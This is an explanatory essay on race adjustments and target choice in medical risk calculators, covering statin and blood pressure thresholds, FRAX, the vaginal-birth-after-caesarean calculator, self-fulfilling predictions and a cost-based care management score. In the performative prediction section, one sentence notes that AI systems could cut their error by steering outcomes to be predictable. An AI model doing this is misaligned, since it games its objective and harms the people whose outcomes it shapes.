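The result depends on several assumptions, mainly that the calculators with race give the true risk. This was clearly false for cardiovascular disease, where the calculator overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*. The survey also lacked some inputs for breast cancer, so Coots and colleagues randomly assigned each woman a family history using the rates for her racial group. These numbers are better evidence of why gains tend to be small than of their exact size.

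If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group than in another, a calculator that includes race will count the difference in diagnosis as a difference in risk, which could make decisions worse. The analysis also assumes needed treatment is worth the same to everyone. Adding race hardly changed the ages of the people correctly selected for treatment, so giving more weight to younger patients would make little difference. But if treatment helps some racial groups more than others, including race could be more valuable than the table indicates.

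The small gain per person also depends on having the right threshold. Suppose statins are worth taking at a risk of 3%, but doctors prescribe them only at 7.5% or above. A patient with a true risk of 8% and an estimate of 7% then goes untreated and misses a gain of 5 percentage points, instead of the 0.5 points it would be if 7.5% were the right threshold.

Scarcity has a similar effect. Coots and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which only people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of the sample, could get statins. Someone just below the cut-off would then miss a gain of about 4.5 points. Adding race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from about 533.

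But if the supply is fixed, much of that gain comes at the expense of other patients. Suppose only one course of treatment is left, and a calculator without race ranks a White patient whose true risk is 11% ahead of a Black patient whose true risk is 14%. Adding race reverses the order. The Black patient gains 6.5 points and the White patient loses 3.5, for a net gain of only 3. When treatment is scarce, including race mainly changes who gets it, as with the waiting list for kidneys.

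### A better score with the old thresholds

American heart guidelines have since replaced the cardiovascular calculator that Coots and colleagues studied, the 2013 *pooled cohort equations*, which had separate formulas for Black and White people and for men and women. In 2023 the American Heart Association released the PREVENT equations, which leave out race, add kidney function and apply from age 30. According to the guideline summary in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, PREVENT ranks people by risk about as well as the old equations and is much better calibrated in every demographic group. Its estimates for the same patient tend to be 40% to 50% lower.

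Doctors had been recommending statins at a 10-year risk of 7.5% on the old equations. Diao, Shi and colleagues, in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (2024), calculated that switching to PREVENT with the same thresholds would reduce the number of adults taking statins or advised to take them by 14.3 million, and the number for blood pressure drugs by 2.62 million. Among people who weren't taking statins and had no other reason to, the number eligible would fall 74%, from 19.3 million to 5.0 million. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that the number eligible fell 78.2% among patients not on statins at a group of primary care clinics.

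Diao and colleagues estimated that the switch could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years, and 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, which is a side effect of statins. The study assumed that statins cut the risk of a heart attack or stroke by 25% and cause diabetes in 1% of the people who take them.

These figures allow a rough check on the threshold. If diabetes were as bad as a heart attack or stroke, and statins had no other drawbacks, the benefit would equal the harm at a risk of 4%, because 25% of 4% is 1%. Most people consider a heart attack or stroke worse than diabetes, which lowers the threshold, while the cost and nuisance of a daily pill raise it. A threshold of 7.5% true risk seems too high unless those other drawbacks are large.

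PREVENT's estimates are 40% to 50% lower than those of the old equations, so the old threshold of 7.5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 4%. The error in the score and the error in the threshold roughly cancelled out. Correcting only the score would have made the predictions more accurate but, on these assumptions, led to worse decisions.

### The thresholds of 2025 and 2026

The guideline committees lowered the thresholds when they adopted PREVENT. The 2025 blood pressure guideline changed the threshold for people with stage 1 hypertension (130–139 over 80–89) from a 10% risk of heart attack or stroke on the old equations to a 7.5% risk on PREVENT, which for this purpose also counts heart failure. Eaton (2025), in *Top Things to Know*, explains that the committee chose 7.5% partly because it was equivalent to earlier thresholds and partly because it matched the patients in drug trials.

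The change barely affected how many people are eligible. Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Shifting Thresholds* that the guideline recommends drugs for 36.6% of adults aged 30 to 79, compared with 36.4% before. The threshold also matters less than it appears to, because people below it should still start medication if three to six months of healthier living don't bring their blood pressure below 130 over 80, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*.

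The 2026 cholesterol guideline made a bigger change. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, give its main thresholds for people without heart disease:

- at a 10-year risk of 5% or more, the guideline recommends treatment
- from 3% to just under 5%, it considers treatment reasonable after a discussion with the patient
- below 3%, it considers a statin reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59, if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL ("bad") cholesterol is 160 to 189 mg/dL

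The committee based the 3% figure on trials in which statins did more good than harm at that level of risk. It also noted that about as many people score above 3% on PREVENT as scored above 5% on the old equations.

The guideline expands or reduces treatment depending on which recommendations one counts. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the firm recommendation covers 3.0 million fewer people than before. The switch to PREVENT removed 10.4 million, and the lower threshold restored 7.4 million. The total rises by 20.8 million if it includes everyone for whom a statin is "reasonable". The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a separate estimate of nearly 25 million.

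Most of this increase comes from changing the target from 10-year to 30-year risk. About 16 million people aged 30 to 59 have a 10-year risk below 3% but a 30-year risk of 10% or more. The change of target affects more people than the switch to PREVENT did.

Diao and colleagues found that the share of people taking statins or recommended for them fell more among Black adults under the firm recommendation and rose less among them under the wider one. The table gives the change for each group in percentage points.

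| Group | Firm recommendation | Including "reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |

The likely reason is that the old equations gave Black adults a higher risk than White adults with the same test results, and PREVENT doesn't. Removing race from the heart risk equations makes Black patients look healthier and moves them further from treatment, which is the opposite of what happened with the kidney equation.

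PREVENT predicts Black adults' risk better than the old equations did, but still not as well as it predicts White adults' risk. Diao and colleagues cite calibration slopes from its developers of 1.26 for Black adults and 1.06 for White adults. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means that the equation underestimates risk. The old equations had slopes of 0.56 and 0.52, so they greatly overestimated risk in both groups. Very roughly, a Black patient whose PREVENT estimate is 4% has a true risk of 5%, which is enough for a firm recommendation. The guideline still considers a statin reasonable at 4%, so whether this patient gets one depends on whether the doctor raises the subject.

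### Fractures, heart surgery and returning cancer

The clearest dispute over whether removing race hurts minority patients concerns FRAX, a calculator that estimates the risk of a fracture in the next ten years. The American version adjusts for race and ethnicity, and two medical societies took opposite positions on the adjustment in 2024.

An American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) task force commissioned a review of how well FRAX predicts fractures in Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people (*The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force*, 2024). The task force recommended calculating fracture risk without race or ethnicity. In *Task force report identifies lack of diversity*, ASBMR says the recommendation doesn't downplay the importance of race, which reflects a mixture of social, political, geographic and environmental influences on health.

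The International Osteoporosis Foundation responded with a position paper, *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care* (Kanis et al., 2024). It recommends keeping race because a calculator without it would "unfairly discriminate against the Black, Asian and Hispanic communities". A bone scan can't replace the adjustment, because Black Americans are half as likely to break a hip as White Americans of the same age, sex and bone density, according to the paper.

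The foundation's use of "discriminate" may seem odd, since removing race would raise Black patients' scores and make them more likely to get treatment. Its argument makes sense if the treatment threshold is right. Suppose drugs are worth taking once the risk of hip fracture reaches 3%, and a White woman's risk is 4% while a similar Black woman's is 2%. If 12% of such women are Black, a score without race gives both women the average of about 3.8%, so both get the drug. The White woman needed it anyway, but the Black woman takes a drug that is likely to do her more harm than good.

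Whether this matters in practice depends on how many Black patients already miss needed treatment for other reasons. The position paper's comparison of fracture rates doesn't address that. But a twofold difference is hard to dismiss as evidence about accuracy. The ASBMR's point that race reflects social conditions is about the cause of the difference, and a calculator can predict well without identifying causes.

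The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator, which also still includes race, adjusts in the opposite direction, so removing race would make surgeons underestimate the risk to Black patients. For the otherwise low-risk bypass patient described earlier, the adjustment adds about one predicted death per 1,000 operations. A difference that small is unlikely to decide whether someone has a bypass, so the adjustment probably matters mainly for patients who are barely fit for surgery.

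Coots and colleagues also cite Khor and colleagues' 2023 article on colorectal cancer recurrence among the evidence that leaving race out could widen health disparities. If doctors use a recurrence score to decide how closely to monitor patients after treatment, an underestimate could delay the discovery of a relapse. Khor's group studied how race affected decisions, but not how much those decisions helped or harmed patients.

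### What patients prefer

Most people in two recent surveys accepted the use of race. In one, a nationally representative survey of 1,750 American adults by Diao and colleagues, 79.8% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20.1% wanted race left out, according to Adibi and Sadatsafavi. The economist Charles Manski similarly thinks doctors should use whatever improves their predictions. The survey result may partly reflect the phrase "all available information", which makes leaving race out sound like ignoring evidence.

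Adibi, Sadatsafavi and their colleagues ran the second survey, of 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups, so it shows a range of views but doesn't represent any one country. Of the respondents, 75.3% were comfortable with a medical calculator using race or ethnicity, and 87.9% were comfortable if their doctor explained the reason for it. Only 12.8% agreed that doctors should never use race or ethnicity in clinical decisions.

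Fewer respondents (47.1%) were comfortable with a calculator that used a common substitute, their postal code, which developers sometimes include as a sign of poverty or poor living conditions. The fullest version of PREVENT accepts a neighbourhood deprivation score based on postal code.

Patients and specialists also disagreed about lung tests. In the survey, 40.0% of patients preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% preferred the averaged one. In another survey, of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific equations and 64% recommended the averaged one. The specialists probably knew more about the evidence, but the choice also depends on which mistakes people would rather risk, and patients' views on that question count at least as much.

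People can accept race as an input and still reject the categories that calculators offer. In the international survey, between 22.1% and 42.9% of respondents, depending on the calculator, didn't see themselves in any of the categories. A calculator that is more accurate on average may still give these patients the wrong answer, because someone has to choose a category that doesn't fit them.

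## Predicting vaginal birth after a caesarean

A woman who has had a caesarean can usually choose, in her next pregnancy, between scheduling another one and attempting labour. A vaginal birth avoids surgery, and each further caesarean adds risk to later pregnancies. But an attempt that ends in an unplanned caesarean causes more complications than a planned caesarean, so her chance of success matters. Since 2007 many American doctors have estimated that chance with a calculator that included race until 2021. A vaginal birth, unlike a heart attack, can happen only if the woman attempts labour, and whether she does may depend on the prediction.

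### The 2007 calculator

William Grobman and colleagues built the calculator for the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a research group funded by the National Institutes of Health. *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007) explains that they fitted a logistic regression to 7,660 women at 19 academic centres who had had one caesarean and then attempted labour. It uses six facts that a doctor can collect at the first prenatal visit:

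- age
- body mass index
- race or ethnicity (Black, Hispanic or neither)
- any earlier vaginal birth
- a vaginal birth since the caesarean
- whether the reason for the caesarean could recur, as when labour stalls

Kimani (2024), in *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms*, notes that the developers had also identified factors such as marital status and insurance but left them out, and that most other countries use a version with no race term.

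Logistic regression works with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Recording a woman as Black or Hispanic roughly halves her odds. Suppose two women have the same age, body mass index and medical history. If the White woman's odds are 2 to 1, her score is 67%. The Black woman's odds are then 1 to 1, and her score is 50%. (Murthy (2022), in *Race/Ethnicity and VBAC Calculator*, describes the chance itself as falling by half, which overstates the effect.)

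The gap between the scores of a White woman and an otherwise identical Black woman depends on how high the scores are. When the White woman's score is 90%, the Black woman's is 82%, which is 8 percentage points lower. The gap is widest, at about 17 points, when the White woman's score is just under 60%.

The MFMU Network had found that women with scores below 60% who attempted labour had twice the rate of complications of women with similar scores who scheduled a caesarean, and some clinics set their cut-off close to 60%. For *Automating Racism* (2024), Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites. One doctor described a policy of performing a caesarean if the score was below 63% and offering labour if it was above. Under that policy, the White woman in the example could attempt labour and the Black woman could not. To reach 63%, a Black woman needed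 a history that would have given a White woman a score of about 77%.

Another patient in the study, Beatriz, had a Hispanic mother and a White father. Her score was 40% if she was recorded as Hispanic and 56% if she was recorded as White, and her hospital used cut-offs. Her obstetrician, who thought she looked White, asked whether she was sure she wanted to be recorded as Hispanic, since it would lower her score.

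### The version without race

In *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean in Term Gestations*, Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) refitted the calculator to data from the same registry. They dropped race, entered height and weight separately, and added chronic high blood pressure treated with medication. The version without race had a C statistic of 0.75, the same as the old one, and its predicted chances closely matched the observed ones.

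A score can be well calibrated overall and still be inaccurate for particular groups. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, report that attempts at labour after a caesarean across the United States succeeded for 77.2% of White women, 75.0% of Hispanic women, 71.0% of Asian women and 67.0% of Black women. Unless the other inputs account for the difference, a race-free score will overestimate Black women's chances. The same figures suggest that the old adjustment for Hispanic women was much too large. It lowered their odds of success by 50%, while their observed odds were only about 11% lower than White women's, although these raw rates don't allow for differences in age, weight or history.

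The new version's predictions also depend on earlier doctors' decisions. Rubashkin and colleagues point out that it treats every previous caesarean as clinically necessary, although Black and Hispanic women may have more unnecessary ones. If a doctor performed a caesarean too soon in a woman's first labour and recorded that the labour had stalled, the calculator lowers her predicted chance of a vaginal birth next time.

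Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, cite a review of 302 women who attempted labour. Among Black women who gave birth vaginally, 43.9% would have had an unfavourable score with race included and 12.1% without it. For Hispanic women, the figures were 44.6% and 9.5%. These percentages are a good measure of how many vaginal births a cut-off could have prevented. But any change that raises scores will lower them, so a fair comparison also needs the number of women whose scores became favourable but who needed a caesarean after attempting labour.

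Hikade and colleagues found no change in attempts or vaginal births after the revision, overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*, however, Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025) found that the odds of attempting labour in one health system were 63% higher in 2021–2024 than in 2017–2020, though the success rate of those attempts did not change significantly. Hikade and colleagues' national result deserves more weight, because the smaller study, of 1,905 births, had no comparison group and something else at those hospitals could explain the increase.

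One reason for the lack of change may be that many clinicians' advice never depended on the race term. Rubashkin and colleagues found that some had stopped using the calculator and others already entered every patient as White. Other clinicians may not have known about the revision. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* describes a later survey of 125 New York clinicians, in which 65% used a calculator and 23% did not know it had changed.

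### Women who never attempt labour

The developers could observe success only in women who attempted labour. Those who scheduled a caesarean are missing from the data, and they may have differed in ways the calculator doesn't record.

Suppose 100 women have identical values for every input to a calculator. Doctors encourage the 50 whose pregnancies look most promising to try a vaginal birth. Only those 50 try, and 40 succeed. If the other 50 had tried, 25 would have succeeded. A calculator fitted to the women who tried gives all 100 a score of 80%, but their true average chance is 65%. If women with poorer prospects had been more likely to try, the score would be too low instead. The C statistic and the calibration curve can't reveal either error, because researchers calculate both from only the women who tried.

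A cut-off makes this harder to correct. If women who score 55% really have a 70% chance, a hospital with a 63% cut-off won't find out unless it makes exceptions, because women who score below the cut-off don't otherwise attempt labour there. Destiny, a Black patient in Rubashkin's study, had a score of 12%, but her obstetrician supported her decision to try and she gave birth vaginally. Her success doesn't show that the score was wrong, since about one in eight women with that score should succeed if it is accurate.

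Selection also complicates the best evidence in the calculator's favour. *Quality Initiative to Reduce Failed Trial of Labor after Cesarean* (2022) reports what happened when one hospital made the score a standard part of counselling. Among women with scores below 60%, the share who had labour induced fell from 17% to 5%. The success rate of attempts at vaginal birth rose from 67% to 78%, but the share of all the women who gave birth vaginally only rose from 32% to 34%. Fewer women went through a labour that ended in surgery, which is a real benefit. But the higher success rate doesn't mean that labour became safer or easier for any given woman, because different women were attempting it, and fewer women in the later group had a history of stalled labour.

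### Predictions that change outcomes

A score can also affect how staff care for a woman in labour. The decision to perform an unplanned caesarean depends partly on the doctor's judgement, and a doctor who expects one may operate sooner. Bervell and colleagues warn that the race term could therefore become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of problem *performative prediction* in 2020. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) accordingly treats the prediction as one of the causes of the outcome. The average error of a model θ once people are using it is

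PR(θ) = E<sub>*z* ~ *D*(θ)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; θ)],

where *z* is a patient together with her outcome, ℓ is the error of the model's prediction for her, E is an average, and *D*(θ) is the population of patients and outcomes that results from using the model. In ordinary prediction, *D* would be the same whichever model people used.

If a hospital scheduled a caesarean for every woman with a low score, a calculator that gave every woman a 0% chance of a vaginal birth would never be wrong. A model can therefore reduce its error either by predicting better or by making outcomes easier to predict. The same is possible for AI systems whose forecasts influence events.

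There is little direct evidence that the birth calculator changes care during labour. *MFMU TOLAC Calculator* (2022) compared 204 attempted vaginal births at one centre and found success rates of 78.5% when staff had calculated a score and 70.9% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was small, and encouragement from high scores could have offset discouragement from low ones.

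A different calculator, which predicts caesareans after induced labour, is a clearer example. After a hospital adopted it, the caesarean rate fell by more than 8 percentage points, according to *Maternal Morbidity and Birth Satisfaction After Implementation of a Validated Calculator*. Among women with a predicted risk below 20%, caesareans for failed induction stopped. The researchers suggest that a low predicted risk gave patients and staff the confidence to persist. If so, the prediction helped cause the outcome it predicted, and the women benefited.

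### A harmful model that still predicts well

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out when the effect is harmful and whether accuracy statistics would reveal it. They consider two groups of patients, one treatment and a yes-or-no outcome. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The researchers call a model harmful if one group does worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its C statistic stays the same or rises.

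They prove that the model is always self-fulfilling if the treatment makes the outcome more likely in both groups. When the outcome is good and doctors used to treat everyone, such a model is also harmful, because it leads doctors to withhold a useful treatment from the group already expected to do worse. That group's results then fall further behind, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

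Suppose a maternity ward gives all women extra time when labour slows. Of 100 women with high scores, 80 give birth vaginally, as do 60 of 100 women with low scores. The ward then either restricts the extra time to women with high scores, or keeps it for everyone and also gives women with low scores a dedicated midwife.

| Policy | Vaginal births, high scores | Vaginal births, low scores | C statistic |
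|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for everyone | 80 | 60 | 0.62 |
| Extra time for high scores only | 80 | 40 | 0.71 |
| Extra midwife for low scores | 80 | 75 | 0.54 |

Restricting the extra time results in 20 fewer vaginal births but improves the model's C statistic, whereas adding a midwife results in 15 more and worsens it. Someone monitoring only that statistic would keep the harmful policy and might withdraw the helpful one.

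A calibration check would show that something had changed, because women with a predicted chance of 60% now succeed 40% or 75% of the time. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changes no one's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. We should therefore expect poor calibration from any model that affects outcomes, whether it improves or worsens them. The usual response, refitting the model to recent data, could hide the harm. In the second row, refitting would lower the predicted chance from 60% to 40%. The model would then be well calibrated, with a C statistic of 0.71, and staff would have new evidence that women with low scores do badly.

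Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to judge a model by its effect on treatment and on patients' outcomes. The best test is a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares their patients with other clinicians' patients. They also recommend building models that predict what would happen to a patient with and without treatment.

Their proof doesn't show that the birth calculator did harm, because it assumes that doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. Before the calculator existed, some women attempted labour and others didn't. But the example does show why a C statistic of 0.75 can't tell us whether the calculator did harm. The before-and-after studies of the calculator are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be.

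### Informing a choice or making it

Defenders of the calculator can reply that it was meant only to inform a woman's choice. The MFMU Network states on its *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean* web page that the estimates aren't intended to be the only basis for care decisions. In *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) leaves the final decision to the patient, after counselling. Rubashkin and colleagues add that professional guidelines advise against restricting access based on relative risk, since the absolute risks are small. But ACOG (2017) also called the likelihood of success important in determining who is "an appropriate candidate" for labour, and a hospital could take that as support for a cut-off.

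The case for leaving the choice to the patient is strong, because women want different things. Under the threshold formula, a 60% cut-off implies that, compared with a planned caesarean, the harm of a failed attempt at labour is 1.5 times the benefit of a successful one. A woman who wants several more children may care more about avoiding another operation. If she considers the benefit of success twice as large as the harm of failure, she should attempt labour at any chance of success above one in three. Another woman may prefer a planned caesarean even when her odds are good. Justine, a White patient in Rubashkin's study, scored 77% and scheduled one.

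In practice, some clinicians made the choice for their patients. Rubashkin and colleagues cite a national survey of nurse-midwives in which 40% said the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and another 21% reported that cut-offs were used to prohibit or discourage labour. When Chloe, a Black patient with a score of 25%, asked about a vaginal birth, her obstetrician said they would schedule a caesarean and explained the score only when Chloe pressed for reasons. Other clinicians used the score to open a discussion, and the two sites that supplied most of the study's data had no cut-offs. The interviews show that the calculator restricted some women's choices, but they don't show how often this happened.

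The reply therefore fairly describes what the developers intended, but it doesn't justify a hospital turning away everyone who scores below 63%. Removing race from the calculator doesn't prevent this, because the hospital can apply the same cut-off to the new score.

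## A health programme score trained to predict cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Those who enrol get a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who gets a place. Industry estimates suggest this kind of software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

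One of the most widely used scores did not take race as an input, and it predicted its target about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the target, the patient's medical costs in the coming year.

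### Equal scores, unequal illness

The software scored patients using their insurance claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received more information about them and considered whether the programme would help.

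Companies rarely let outsiders examine such software, but these researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could compare each score with the patient's later costs and with how ill the patient was that year.

The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients cost an average of $5,147 over the year, and care for White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

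Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from other studies that an HbA1c difference of that size goes with a 30% difference in the risk of death.

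### Why cost understates need

The score could predict cost accurately and still understate how ill Black patients were, because health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis.

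Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

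Suppose, hypothetically, that each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's bills but $2,500 to a Black patient's, because the Black patient sees fewer specialists. If both have four conditions, their annual bills will be $12,000 and $10,000. If the score predicts both bills perfectly and the hospital enrols everyone above $11,000, only the White patient is enrolled, and the Black patient would need a fifth condition to qualify.

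Predicting cost more accurately therefore doesn't solve the problem, and adding race as an input would help little. Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than White patients with the same score, so including race would raise their predicted costs by roughly that much, far too little to close a 26% gap in illness. In the dispute over the kidney equation, most people agreed on the target and argued about whether to use race to predict it more accurately, whereas here the target itself was the problem. Coots, Linn and colleagues make the same distinction in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* and call this kind of fault *label bias*, since "label" is another word for the target in a model's training data.

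### What a fairer score would change

In the study's best-known result, a simulation raised the Black share of patients above the threshold for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

This probably overstates what any real score could achieve. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which nobody could know in advance. It also never gave a healthy White patient's place to a sicker White patient, although many sick White patients must have been below the threshold too.

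A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and left out race, but each had a different target:

- total cost over the year
- "avoidable" cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays
- the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year

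The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. A random 3% of patients would account for about 3% of each outcome, so higher percentages mean better prediction.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
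| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, including the two it wasn't trained on, so someone comparing only accuracy could have justified choosing any of them. But if a programme had 300 places for 10,000 patients, the total cost model would select about 42 Black patients and the chronic conditions model about 80.

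Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance "notably similar", which slightly overstates the similarity. Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost reduces the selected group's share of costs by about a quarter and increases its share of illness by about two fifths, and a health system would notice both changes. Still, the choice of patients changes more than the accuracy does, because two models can each find many high-need patients without finding the same ones.

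Doctors reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile, so they could have corrected some of the score's faults, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling people at random from among those with the same score would have given 18.3%, and by the researchers' own test the difference could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had chosen the people with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%. The claims data already contained the information needed to do better, but nobody had turned it into a number for the doctors to use.

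### Objections to using illness instead

A count of chronic conditions is also biased, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has recorded. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, give the example of cancer screening. Affluent communities have higher recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer partly because doctors there look harder for them, so a model trained on diagnoses could direct more screening to people who already get plenty.

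This bias probably hid some of Black patients' illness in the hospital's data, because they had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), which gave doctors fewer chances to diagnose them. If so, the true gap in illness was larger than the count indicates, and a model trained on the count would still rank Black patients too low. That is a reason to look for a better measure of health, but it doesn't justify going back to cost.

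The test results help here because a blood pressure reading doesn't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. The researchers' creatinine results are weaker evidence because creatinine can be higher in Black patients than in other patients whose kidneys filter equally well, as in the kidney studies.

A simple count also gives every condition equal weight, so mild high blood pressure counts as much as heart failure.

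The other main objection is that these programmes are partly meant to save money, so cost is a proper target. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the developer's choice was reasonable, and it was also the usual one in the industry. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Total cost is the right target for an insurer setting next year's budget, but a worse one for choosing whom to enrol, even if saving money is the only aim, because the programme can't reduce most of a patient's bills. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs. The patients selected by a model trained on avoidable cost accounted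 for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the total cost model, and the group included about 50% more Black patients. On this evidence, the hospital could have both served its financial aim better and narrowed the racial gap.

Avoidable cost is also an imperfect target, because it includes every emergency visit and hospital stay, whether or not better care would have prevented it. A health system needs to know how much the programme would help each patient. Someone with advanced cancer may be very ill and expensive to treat but gain little from a care coordinator, while someone with poorly controlled diabetes may gain a lot. Estimating that benefit requires evidence about how similar patients do with and without the programme, which is much harder to get than a year of bills. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

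Changing the target also means that some people lose places, because places in the programme are limited, as donor kidneys are. Paulus and Kent distinguish decisions like this, in which everyone wants a high score, from decisions such as whether to take a statin, in which patients just want an accurate prediction. The case for changing the target is that the people who gain places are sicker than those who lose them.

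### What the developer did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

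This was a test on past data. The 2019 paper describes plans to include the improvements in a future version, but it doesn't report that any hospital had started using one. Paulus and Kent wrote the next year that the algorithm "was remedied", citing only that paper. A later review by Coots and colleagues still describes the benefit to Black patients as an estimate. None of these publications shows that the score in use changed or that more Black patients enrolled as a result.

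The 84% also measures how closely scores match illness across the two groups, not how many patients would cross the threshold for getting a nurse.

### The American rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it explicitly to "patient care decision support tools", which include any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), sets three requirements for hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations:

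- they must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools
- they must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics
- they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify

The second and third requirements have applied since May 1, 2025. HHS added them after organisations commented that it was hard to tell whether a tool had discriminatory features, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The law firm also lists risk assessment and eligibility tools among the tools the rule covers, so a care management score is very likely covered too.

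Checking a model's inputs is a practical way to find a race coefficient but rarely reveals a badly chosen target. The rule would require a hospital to identify the cost score only because the score uses age and sex. If a similar score used only diagnoses and past bills, only the general ban would apply. Paulus and Kent point out that label bias is hard to detect from a model's own data, because the outcome means something different in each group. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with medical records, a check the rule doesn't specifically require.

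The requirements were still in the federal code in mid-July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains that those parts concerned gender identity.

A more important change came on July 24, 2026, when HHS removed *disparate impact* from its regulations under Title VI, the 1964 civil rights law on race and national origin (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*). A practice has a disparate impact if its effect is discriminatory, whatever its purpose. The rule took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

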